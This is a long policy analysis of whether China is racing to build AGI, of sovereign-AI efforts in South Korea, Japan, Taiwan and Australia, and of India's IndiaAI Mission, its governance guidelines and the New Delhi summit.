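A state that wanted to build AGI first would probably gather its best chips in one place and give them to one team. Transformer finds no concerted move by China to do this. The Five-Year Plan does call for a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer, in the forum published by DigiChina, explains that it is meant to send work to partly idle data centres so that the country gets more out of its existing hardware. Other measures push buyers towards Chinese chips. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when officials compare bids, and some data centres that run Chinese AI processors reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for power.

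There are also signs of larger ambitions. The plan orders feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which would be useful for frontier training. Amadori and colleagues note that the Bank of China, a state bank, has announced 1 trillion yuan in support for AI and robotics. Neither amounts to a Manhattan Project, since the clusters are at the study stage and the money is spread over a whole industry.

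Chinese companies spend about a sixth as much on AI infrastructure as American ones. This could mean that Beijing prefers adoption to AGI, or that it badly wants AGI but can't pay for it. DeepSeek's founder said that his company can't afford to train the largest models, not that it doesn't want to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. China's focus on adoption may therefore be partly a response to US export controls, and it could change once the country's chip supply improves.

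When Washington cleared Nvidia's H200 chips for sale to China in 2026, Chinese officials reportedly left many of them waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing had believed that a few months' lead in AGI would decide the century, it would have taken every chip it could get. Instead, it chose to protect its own chipmakers' market, which may benefit China over ten years but deprives its AI companies of training time now. That choice is consistent with a long contest for independence and hard to reconcile with a short race to AGI.

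The Chinese authorities also let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the country's best model, which suggests that they don't expect the technology to give them mastery over their rivals. Rendall and colleagues argue that neither China nor the United States yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington's sales of H200s suggest it hasn't consistently been racing either. Chinese officials have become more guarded, though. According to reports cited by Amadori and colleagues, they have warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that the travellers might reveal confidential information.

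### What Beijing offers developing countries

Abroad, Chinese leaders speak of AI as a public good that rich countries should share. At a conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to Fudan University. The plan covers infrastructure, data, standards, safety and help for poorer countries. The Wire China quotes its call for "global solidarity" to realise AI's potential while keeping it safe, controllable and fair. The American Action Plan, published only days earlier, was titled "Winning the Race", a contrast that suited Chinese diplomats very well.

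A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, among them Russia, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xi Jinping said that China was answering the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

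A commentary from CISS, an institute for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, shows how this message counters the American one. It argues that when Americans stress existential risks from frontier models, they make US companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it, which leaves countries without such companies as spectators. China instead calls AI safety a global public good that a few nations should not monopolise. A minister in Jakarta or Islamabad can like that message without trusting China, because it includes countries that have no frontier laboratories.

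China is offering developing countries less in practice than its language suggests. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for more than a hundred countries. Free models are worth far more to these countries, but companies provide them and would do so without the new organisation.

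All this is diplomacy, so it deserves less weight than domestic documents that Chinese officials have to implement. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would have good reasons to talk about sharing it. The offer also serves China's own interests. Caixin Global (2026) interprets the new organisation as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. Countries that adopt Chinese standards will find it easier to buy Chinese products, and Washington likewise hopes to attract customers with its export packages. The two governments are knowingly competing for the same buyers.

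### Whether there is a race anyway

The historian Niall Ferguson holds the opposite view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physics. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees about the companies but doubts that the superpowers are racing, and others share that doubt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that a race to AGI is under way, despite Altman's and Amodei's statements that democracies need to get there first. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl (2026) argues that the United States and China are "not converging on the same path to AI leadership".

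Beijing's intentions may matter less than both camps assume. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are trying to build the best models they can, and their best is about three months behind. If the dominance doctrine is right, one of them could come close to the decisive threshold even if no official ever set out to reach it. The Communist Party could then take control of the company, and the wording of its Five-Year Plan would hardly stop it. An American official who believes in the threshold and sees close competition between models can therefore worry about this without believing in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

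The argument undermines the common claim that Beijing is already sprinting towards AGI and America therefore has no time for safety rules. The published plans don't support that claim, and the chips left in Hong Kong are evidence against it. It persists in Washington mostly because people repeat it to each other. The sprint is a fiction, but the competition over chips, customers and weapons is real, and Chinese leaders describe it in their own documents. The argument therefore does not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless or that chip controls are pointless.

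Finally, Rendall and colleagues predict that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely believed, and a 2026 collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge also warns that the framing can be self-fulfilling. The clause on general AI that entered the Five-Year Plan eight months after Washington published "Winning the Race" is weak evidence that this is happening, because Chinese officials had other reasons to add it by then, including DeepSeek's success and three years of rapid progress in AI everywhere. A change in behaviour would be better evidence. If Beijing told its laboratories to stop publishing their best models, let in all the foreign chips it could get, and gave most of those chips to one project, China would have joined the United States in a race to AGI.

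## Sovereign AI in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia

Officials in Tokyo, Seoul, Taipei and Canberra can't settle whether China is racing for AGI, but they can see that their economies are starting to rely on AI models and that foreign companies build the best ones. Many of these officials want sovereign AI, meaning a state's control over some or all layers of the AI its economy and government depend on. All four governments are rich US partners, and each holds a different part of the technology stack, so their experience shows how much control a government can gain through money and good relations with Washington.

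### Owning, replacing and hosting

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and proposes two fractions, each from 0 to 1, to measure it. The first divides the computing power from a country's own sources by all the computing power it has. The second does the same for each generation of frontier models. A country that shut out foreign data centres and kept one small one of its own would score 1 on the first fraction, so a high score doesn't mean that a country has enough AI. Clancy and Naugle therefore measure national AI power separately. It is unclear how they would count a Korean state data centre full of Nvidia chips.

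Whether a country controls a layer of the AI stack depends on what "control" means. A country owns a layer if people subject to its laws run it and can keep renewing it without permission from abroad. It can replace a supplier if it buys the layer from abroad but could switch to another supplier before a cutoff did serious damage. It merely hosts a layer if the equipment is on its soil but a foreign company decides what runs there and for whom.

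| Layer | Owning it | Being able to replace the supplier | Merely hosting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power from domestic sources | Several fuel exporters, and enough storage to wait out a change | A foreign company's power plant for its own data centre |
| Chips | Designing and making AI processors, and the machines that make them | Software that runs on more than one company's chips | A foreign company's chip factory |
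| Data centres | A domestic operator using software it can maintain itself | Applications and data that can move to another cloud | An American cloud company's local site |
| Models | Weights trained at home, and people who can train the next version | An open-weight model already tested on the country's own machines | An American model running in a local building |
| Data | The right and the ability to collect, use and withhold it | Copies in formats that other systems can read | Records stored locally in a supplier's own format |
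| Law | Rules that courts can enforce against every important supplier | Not applicable | Local rules for a service that a foreign government can stop |

According to Tran, a ministry that leaves its cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, transfer large datasets, replace its login and monitoring systems, rebuild the models it has adapted and retrain its staff. It can have full legal authority over a service and still have no practical way to move it. The ministry needs what Tran calls "retained option value", the practical alternatives that remain after it commits to one technology.

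A second supplier also helps less if it is subject to the same government. An Australian bank that can switch from Amazon to Microsoft has protected itself against a price rise, but not against an order from the US government.

No country owns every layer of the AI stack. Even the United States and China still need foreign lithography machines. For a smaller country, money becomes an obstacle long before lithography does. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion this year. Clancy and Naugle add that AI needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people all at once, but each takes a different amount of time to obtain. A country can buy chips faster than it can build power lines or train engineers, and the scarcest input limits the rest.

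So a government has to choose which layers of AI to own, which to keep replaceable, and which it will settle for hosting. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia start from very different positions.

| Layer | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Imports most of its fuel | Imports most of its fuel | Imports nearly all its energy | Exports coal and gas |
| Chips | Makes memory, buys AI processors | Makes equipment and materials, buys AI processors | Makes AI processors, mostly to American designs | Buys them |
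| Models | Several trained from scratch | A large one under development | Mostly American open-weight models, adapted | Buys them |
| General AI law | In force since January 2026 | In force since 2025, without penalties | In force since January 2026, without penalties | None in the 2025 plan |

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea has tried hardest to develop its own AI models. President Lee Jae Myung's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and in June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The target was a model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the leading ones. The government lends the teams chips and drops the weakest after each round.

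The South Korean government first chose five teams for its contest, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, which is part of the country's biggest internet company. Naver's model read images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen, and officials ruled that the model was not independent enough. That was a strict reading of sovereignty, since Naver had the weights and Alibaba could not take them back. But the contest was also meant to show that Koreans could train every part of a model themselves. A start-up, Motif Technologies, later filled one of the empty places.

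In the second round, in August, the ministry eliminated Motif, even though its model had the highest score of the four teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Motif's model scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. According to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, this put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Motif asked to see the detailed scores, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. In October, the other three teams were still the only ones left.

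The scoring system explains how this could happen. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert reviews 35 and user tests 25. The index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. The gap between the best and worst teams was just 4 points on benchmarks overall, 2.4 in the expert reviews and 5 in the user tests, so a team that led by 4 points on benchmarks could lose up to 7.4 elsewhere. Officials said that Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable. Teams had been accused of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

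These weights make sense for getting Korean companies and ministries to use Korean AI, but much less sense for rivalling OpenAI, and the government had promised to do both. When the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, announced the results, he said they strengthened Korea's position as "one of the world's three leading AI powers", but the model he had just eliminated was the best evidence that Korea held that position.

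### A second, bigger project

By then, Claude Mythos had led the government to doubt its own design for the contest. Anthropic had previewed the model in April 2026, and it alarmed several governments because it might help hackers. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the contest's evaluation system outdated by global standards, and wrote that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider. His argument is close to the dominance doctrine, applied to a country that expects to be on the losing side. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes the lawmaker Han Dong-hoon's reply that American and Chinese AI had been advancing in 2025 too, and "What was lacking was our strategy".

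The ministry now plans a separate frontier project, due to start in March 2027. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the state would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) as a shareholder, so that the public gets part of any profit, and the companies would have to match that investment. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. At nearly $290,000 a chip, that sum presumably also covers servers and networking. The other 800 billion won would buy training data, roughly a trillion high-quality tokens (words or parts of words) according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. The goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models.

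Amazon spends $3.5 billion in about six days. But training a single model costs far less than Amazon's data centres, and Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier with much less money than their American rivals. With 10,000 of the newest chips, a competent team could train a strong model. It's less clear that it could train a new one every few months, as staying near the frontier requires.

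The original contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027. Each can join the frontier project or concentrate on models for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and ministries to drop the national foundation model as soon as a better Korean one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The 95 percent target failed for the same reason, since it measured the Korean teams against a leader that kept improving, on a scale somebody else had built.

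South Korea can at least fund its AI plans. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) quotes President Lee's November budget speech, in which he promised that sum, about $16 billion, for AI, semiconductors, robotics and data centres in 2027, nearly twice this year's amount. Money for the frontier project is additional and comes from a new fund, financed mostly by extra tax revenue from the boom in memory chips, which South Korea already makes. Parliament passed the budget on 2 December, despite the opposition's argument that the extra revenue should repay debt (*National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, The Korea Times, 2026). *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안* (조, 2026) reports that the compromise cut the fund's spending programmes from 45.4 to 39 trillion won, so the frontier project may end up with less than planned.

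To encourage adoption, the ministry also proposed 250 billion won for free chatbots built on Korean models, enough to serve about ten million users a day. The chatbots would bring the national models users they might not attract on their own.

South Korea also has the most demanding AI law of the four countries, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. "High-impact" uses, such as hiring, lending and health care, require risk management and human oversight. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, so the government has someone to hold responsible for a model it doesn't control. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. American AI companies won't change their plans to avoid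 a fine of that size, though they might do so to avoid a public dispute with a large customer.

### Japan's bet on robots

Japan's government is unusually frank about being behind in AI. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan. The act contains no penalties, but officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, and companies are supposed to cooperate. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which followed in December, aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and warns that Japan trails even some countries with smaller economies and that the gap grows every year, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025).

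According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), Japan's AI plan presents the technology as a matter of industrial competitiveness and national security. But officials worried mainly that Japan lagged in using it. In the figures behind the draft, 26.7 percent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 68.8 percent in the United States and 81.2 percent in China (TRT World, 2025). The Chinese figure can't describe the whole country. China's internet registry counted 515 million users in June 2025, about 37 percent of the population, and surveys that recruit people online tend to over-represent keen users. Japan is probably still behind, but by less than its planners feared. The draft set usage targets of 50 percent and eventually 80 percent, and officials hoped for about 1 trillion yen of private investment in research.

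Six months later the government revised the plan, largely because of how models like Claude Mythos could affect cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft promised closer work with foreign governments and AI developers. A country that doesn't own the dangerous models has to ask their makers for help. A translation from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), dated 14 July, still has a separate section on AI governance.

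Japan chose a narrower goal for its AI models than South Korea did. In June 2026 the industry ministry commissioned Noetra, a consortium owned mainly by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, to build a model that handles language, images, video and sensor data and can control robots. Noetra will receive up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years. The first 387.3 billion yen is for this fiscal year, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). 李 reports in *本土模型+千万机器人！* that officials will release more only after checking milestones each year. The government wants ten million AI robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

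*Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) describes the project as an effort to rely less on both American and Chinese AI. Robotics is a sensible place to try because Japanese companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa already make a large share of the world's industrial robots, their factories produce data that OpenAI can't collect from the web, and a shrinking workforce creates demand. The drawback is that focusing on robotics puts Japan in competition with China, even as it avoids competing with Silicon Valley. *AI White Paper 2.0*, which appears on the website of the ruling-party lawmaker Masaaki Taira, describes China as concentrating its investment on physical AI and robotics.

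Japan is also funding domestic chipmaking. By 2025 it had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, more than Noetra's funding ceiling, to Rapidus, which plans to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus uses process technology from IBM and lithography machines from ASML, so success would give Japan an alternative to Taiwanese factories but not to American or Dutch suppliers. As of December 2026, neither project has a product on sale, and most Japanese companies still use American AI.

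### Taiwan's chips and what they can buy

TSMC's dominance in advanced chip-making gives Taiwan the strongest position of the four. Many Taiwanese call this dominance a "silicon shield", hoping that China won't attack Taiwan and that the United States will defend it because both depend on its factories.

The government has started to use this position openly. In June 2025 it required licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC. That September it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office in Pretoria, but it suspended the limits two days later. The retreat suggests that the position is hard to use, because TSMC's customers are mostly American and it is valuable to everyone as a supplier that doesn't cut people off.

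Taiwan's position also invites pressure from friendly governments. Although Taiwan owns its factories, the United States has a large say in whom they supply. In late 2024 Washington told TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and the company complied. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that half of the chips America needs be made domestically, but Taiwan's negotiators rejected the idea. A trade deal in January 2026 nevertheless included $250 billion of investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies. Each factory in Arizona slightly weakens Taiwan's "silicon shield", although Taiwan's rules keep the newest processes at home.

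Energy is the weakest layer of Taiwan's AI stack. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy, shut its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025 and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. A blockade would stop both the chip factories and the data centres.

Taiwan learned early why training data matters. In 2023 researchers at Academia Sinica, the national academy, released a small experimental language model trained partly on Chinese data. When users asked who its country's leader was and when its national day fell, it answered Xi Jinping and 1 October. The academy withdrew it within days. The government's project, TAIDE, adapts open-weight models from Meta and Google using Taiwanese texts. This costs little, corrects the answers about the national day, and fits Washington's definition of AI sovereignty. Taiwan also has copies of the models' weights, so nobody can cut off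 its access to them.

In 2025 Taiwan's cabinet adopted ten AI infrastructure projects, covering sovereign AI, computing power, robots, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which moves data between chips with light. It proposed about NT$30 billion (roughly $1 billion) for 2026 and expects more than NT$15 trillion of economic value by 2040, a forecast that can't yet be checked. Officials speak of turning Taiwan into an "AI island", an ambition more about being indispensable than winning a race. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025, and it took effect the next month. The act sets principles such as transparency, privacy and accountability. It requires ministries to classify risks and adjust their own rules, and leaves penalties to other laws.

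### Australia's decision to buy

Australia has land, sunshine, gas and minerals, but its government has decided not to build a frontier model. The three goals of its National AI Plan of December 2025 are to capture the opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. None of these goals involves outcompeting other countries. Australia has joined the race to adopt AI, but not the other races discussed in this debate.

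In its AI plan, the Australian government cited about A$460 million (around US$300 million) of existing funding and gave A$29.9 million to a new AI safety institute, but set aside nothing for a national foundation model. It also dropped a 2024 proposal for mandatory safety rules in high-risk settings and relied on existing law instead. The government was firmer on data, and in October 2025 it refused to let AI companies train on Australian books and music without permission.

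Amazon promised in 2025 to spend A$20 billion on Australian data centres by 2029, more than forty times the plan's public funding. In the week the plan came out, OpenAI and the Australian operator NextDC announced an A$7 billion computing campus in western Sydney, which they described as sovereign. By the definitions above, it is mostly hosting. An Australian company would own the building, and Australian data could stay in the country, which matters for privacy law, but the models would belong to an American company that has to obey US government orders.

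Australia still has a decent case for buying foreign AI. Twenty-seven million people are a small market for a national model, and a weak one would leave hospitals and schools with worse tools for the sake of national pride. Australia already trusts the United States with its submarines and its most secret intelligence, part of which Amazon is to store under a A$2 billion contract. If Washington cut Australia off from AI, Australia would have more serious problems than the loss of AI. But this argument applies better to a break between the two governments than to a policy that affects Australia unintentionally, such as the US order of June 2026, which applied to foreigners in general, including allies. Australia could protect itself against a repeat quite cheaply by keeping a good open-weight model running on machines that an Australian body owns, but the 2025 plan did not fund one.

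### Whether the term is a sales pitch

Critics call sovereign AI a slogan that chip and cloud companies use to sell more of their products, and they have plenty of evidence. Nvidia did much to popularise the term. In October 2025 it announced more than 260,000 chips for South Korea's government and companies. More than four-fifths of the state's planned investment in the Korean frontier model would go on Nvidia hardware. The government seems to have been swayed by a sales pitch, since it wants to depend less on American companies but responded with a record order to one of them.

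The best reply is that this spending leaves a country less dependent on its suppliers than renting a model would. A country with its own chips and a copy of the weights can keep running its existing models for years after a supplier stops selling, which gives it time to find another. Nvidia's profit from the spending doesn't make it worthless to the country.

However, the reply justifies some investments much better than others. It supports owning a reserve of chips, training engineers and keeping a tested open-weight model ready. It doesn't support paying an American cloud company extra for a "sovereign" contract that the company could still be ordered to break. It is weakest for a new national frontier model, because South Korea would be spending billions to match Chinese models that it can already download for free.

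Seoul still has reasons to spend the money. South Korea is a US ally that hosts 28,500 American troops, and it may not want Chinese models in its ministries or its army. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their models, and the best American open-weight model is about half a year behind the frontier. A Korean model would be worth the money if the strongest models could no longer be bought or downloaded, as Bae fears. If that is unlikely, Taiwan's approach of adapting other developers' models provides most of the protection at a small fraction of the price.

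## How India describes AI competition

Like South Korea and Taiwan, India faces a choice between training its own AI models and adapting models built by others, but it has 1.4 billion people and far less public money per person. Most of its official documents describe AI as a public service that the state should help everyone use, and officials tend to measure success by the number of users. Since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, the government has also been paying companies to train national models. Widening access and training models compete for the same budget, and Indian experts disagree about which should get the money.

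### "AI for All"

In February 2018 the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, asked the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to start a national AI programme. NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in June, as a discussion paper with the slogan "AI for All". It proposes that India use AI on problems it shares with other developing countries, such as a shortage of doctors, and then sell those countries the solutions. NITI Aayog expected solutions that worked in India to suit at least 40 percent of the world, and called India an "AI garage" for emerging economies. The paper also reviews American and Chinese plans, but it doesn't propose to beat either country.

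The strategy focused on five fields: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. Digital Watch's *Indian government think-tank releases discussion paper on national AI strategy* reports that the strategy also proposed two tiers of research centres, one for basic research and one for turning the results into products.

In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (2018), Abraham, Hickok and colleagues at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru objected to the idea of India as an AI "garage". They warned against making the country an unregulated testing ground for other countries' benefit, and wanted ethical rules and informed consent in place before anyone tested high-risk systems on Indians.

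Little government funding followed. In 2019 NITI Aayog sought about 75 billion rupees, then roughly $1 billion, while the IT ministry pushed its own plan. The cabinet did not approve a national programme until March 2024.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists at least 10,000 AI chips for shared use, Indian foundation models, finance for start-ups and tools for safe AI. The mission's two mottos, "Making AI in India" and "Making AI Work for India", cover both sides of the later dispute.

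The mission started as a way to give Indians access to computing, but DeepSeek's release of R1 made it more like a contest. Ten days after the release, the IT ministry called for proposals to build Indian foundation models and received 67, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. In March 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau boasted that the mission's 18,693 chips gave India nearly nine times DeepSeek's capacity. The figure is right only if DeepSeek's capacity means the roughly 2,000 chips it used to train one base model. India also had to divide its chips among every start-up, university and ministry that applied, so the comparison shows little about who could train the better model.

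The mission mostly subsidises time on chips offered by private cloud companies instead of buying its own. Applicants ask for time through a government portal, a committee decides, and the state pays part of the bill. By February 2026 the pool had grown to more than 38,000 chips at 65 rupees (around 70 US cents) an hour. The pool can include chips that aren't yet in operation; at an earlier stage, only about 17,374 of the 34,333 contracted chips were running, according to Outlook Business. Reports differ on the subsidy. Start-ups generally get 40 percent off, but a person familiar with the scheme says in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* that the state pays the whole computing bill for companies training foundation models.

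The mission has spent far less than the announced total. It spent 19.24 crore rupees in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government budgeted 2,000 crore for 2025–26 but later cut the estimate to 800 crore, and it budgeted 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if it spends all of that, the mission will have used less than a fifth of its five-year total after three years. Some delay is normal for a new programme that needs suppliers and rules first, but a government that believed in a race to AGI would be unlikely to leave so much of the money unspent.

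The Press Information Bureau contrasts India's shared chips with countries where a few corporations control the infrastructure and so decide "who gets to innovate". But most of the subsidy money has gone to a few recipients. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models accounted for 1,058 of the 1,275 crore rupees committed, or 83 percent. Researchers and students got 0.8 percent, and for some of them the subsidy came to 18 rupees.

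In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a "much larger-scale" second phase of the India AI Mission and expected it to begin in five or six months, according to Rediff's *India AI Mission 2.0*. At the summit the next month, he said it would support research, wider use of AI and more shared computing, according to Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers*. These were statements of intent, and the budget published between the two speeches set the existing mission's funding at half its original allocation for the previous year.

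### Light rules and small models

The IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 discuss the United States and China even less, and mention international competition mostly as a reason to avoid rules that would slow Indian companies. The guidelines are advisory, with no penalties or budget. One of their seven principles favours responsible innovation over restraint, other things being equal, and they recommend dealing with harms such as fraud and deepfakes mainly under existing laws. They also propose a governance group from several ministries, assisted by a committee of experts.

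The finance ministry addressed the contest much more directly in its annual Economic Survey in January 2026. The Survey is advisory, but its chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* is the fullest official account of where India stands. The chapter describes a frontier that a few firms control, with export restrictions limiting access to the best chips. It says catching up would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs" for an approach to AI that it describes as increasingly unsustainable. It argues instead for small, task-specific models, some of which can run on a phone, and for Indian programmers to build on open-weight models.

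The economists think dependence could limit India's diplomatic choices, since they expect governments to use AI in negotiations as they already use semiconductors and critical minerals. They also consider complete self-sufficiency neither feasible nor efficient. The Survey concludes, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*, that "passive consumption" is the riskiest position.

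A simulation supports their caution about scale. The economists modelled Indian data-centre companies over ten years, with each company needing finance, chips and a grid connection before it could expand. Chips were the lasting obstacle in all three scenarios, and cheaper credit only meant that companies started waiting for them sooner. The result is plausible, but it follows partly from the economists' assumptions that India has a small fixed share of world demand and that deliveries are uncertain. They fairly describe the exercise as a stress test.

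They also want India to adopt AI more slowly in some areas. Their proposed AI Economic Council could sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", because automation might destroy office jobs faster than a country with so many workers can replace them. Deferring some uses is hard to combine with a race to adopt AI. If Indian companies hold back a customer-service system to protect jobs, foreign competitors may use it to take their contracts, and India could lose the jobs anyway. The economists also warn that delay could trap firms in low productivity, but they leave the council to find the right pace.

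### AI on the model of Aadhaar and UPI

Indian officials often present AI as the next layer of "digital public infrastructure", the shared systems that government and private services run on. Business Today's *Economic Survey 2026* (2026) lists Aadhaar and UPI among the foundations of the Survey's strategy.

Aadhaar is an identity system that gives a resident a 12-digit number and stores it in a central database with their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. When somebody opens a bank account, the bank can send the number and a fresh fingerprint to the database, which confirms whether they match. More than 1.3 billion people have enrolled, many of whom previously had no document that a bank would accept.

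The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts. A customer scans a shop's code with a payment app and types a PIN. The app sends the request through a central switch to both banks, and within seconds the customer's bank takes out the money and the shop's bank adds it. The bank-owned National Payments Corporation of India operates the switch and sets the rules. Any approved app works with any participating bank, so a small company can enter the market without signing contracts with hundreds of banks. UPI now handles more than 20 billion payments a month.

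The finance ministry's economists want an "AI-OS" on similar lines, with the state as a shareholder. It would pool data-centre capacity, release anonymised public data in machine-readable formats, and host code for developers to share. Vaishnaw has promised an "AI UPI" for health care, education and small businesses, according to Zee Business' *AI Mission 2.0 in pipeline, $200+ billion AI investment expected*. A start-up that wants to diagnose crop disease, for example, could take its data, computing power and basic model from the common pool and concentrate on serving farmers.

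The analogy with payments is good for data but much weaker for models. Hospitals gain from a common record format just as banks gain from a common payment format. Such a format stays useful for decades, while a model goes out of date within months. A payment message also costs almost nothing to process, but every AI answer uses expensive chips and electricity, so a free national service would need a subsidy that grows as more people use it.

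Two apps handle about four-fifths of UPI payments. One is Google Pay, and the other is PhonePe, which is majority-owned by the American retailer Walmart. Indian control of the shared layer didn't give Indian companies the customers, but it did give Indian regulators a strong position, because Google has to follow the payments corporation's rules to use the switch. With AI, the positions could easily be reversed, with Indian companies serving the customers while an American or Chinese company controls the layer underneath.

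### The summit in New Delhi

India presented this approach at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The first summit focused on catastrophic risks. India chose the theme "Welfare for All, Happiness of All" and addressed countries without frontier AI companies. *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, describes Prime Minister Modi comparing AI to nuclear power, which can destroy or do good, and asking what AI could do for people now. Sushant Kumar Yaduka, who teaches public policy near Delhi, saw an attempt to offer a "third-way alternative" centred on the Global South. India joined the US-led Pax Silica the same week, so its position was fairly close to that of the United States.

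The New Delhi Declaration has 91 signatories, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Cuba and Iran. It calls for wider access to basic AI resources, and its signatories endorsed a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Both texts are voluntary and don't require anyone to share chips, datasets or models, which helps to explain why so many signed. The lack of obligations made the declaration acceptable even to the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier and whose chief delegate in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

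Jeremy McKey, in *India & the Olympics of AI*, criticises the organisers' focus on numbers such as 91 signatories, half a million visitors and a Guinness World Record for more than 250,000 pledges to use AI responsibly. McKey, a fellow at Harvard, interprets this as a search for a contest that India can win while the United States and China dominate the main ones. That contest was diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through an economy. McKey notes that people speak of diffusion as if everyone gains from it, but that a country that teaches the rest of the world also gains power over it. McKey also objects to treating wide access as democracy, since an authoritarian government can spread AI quickly too.

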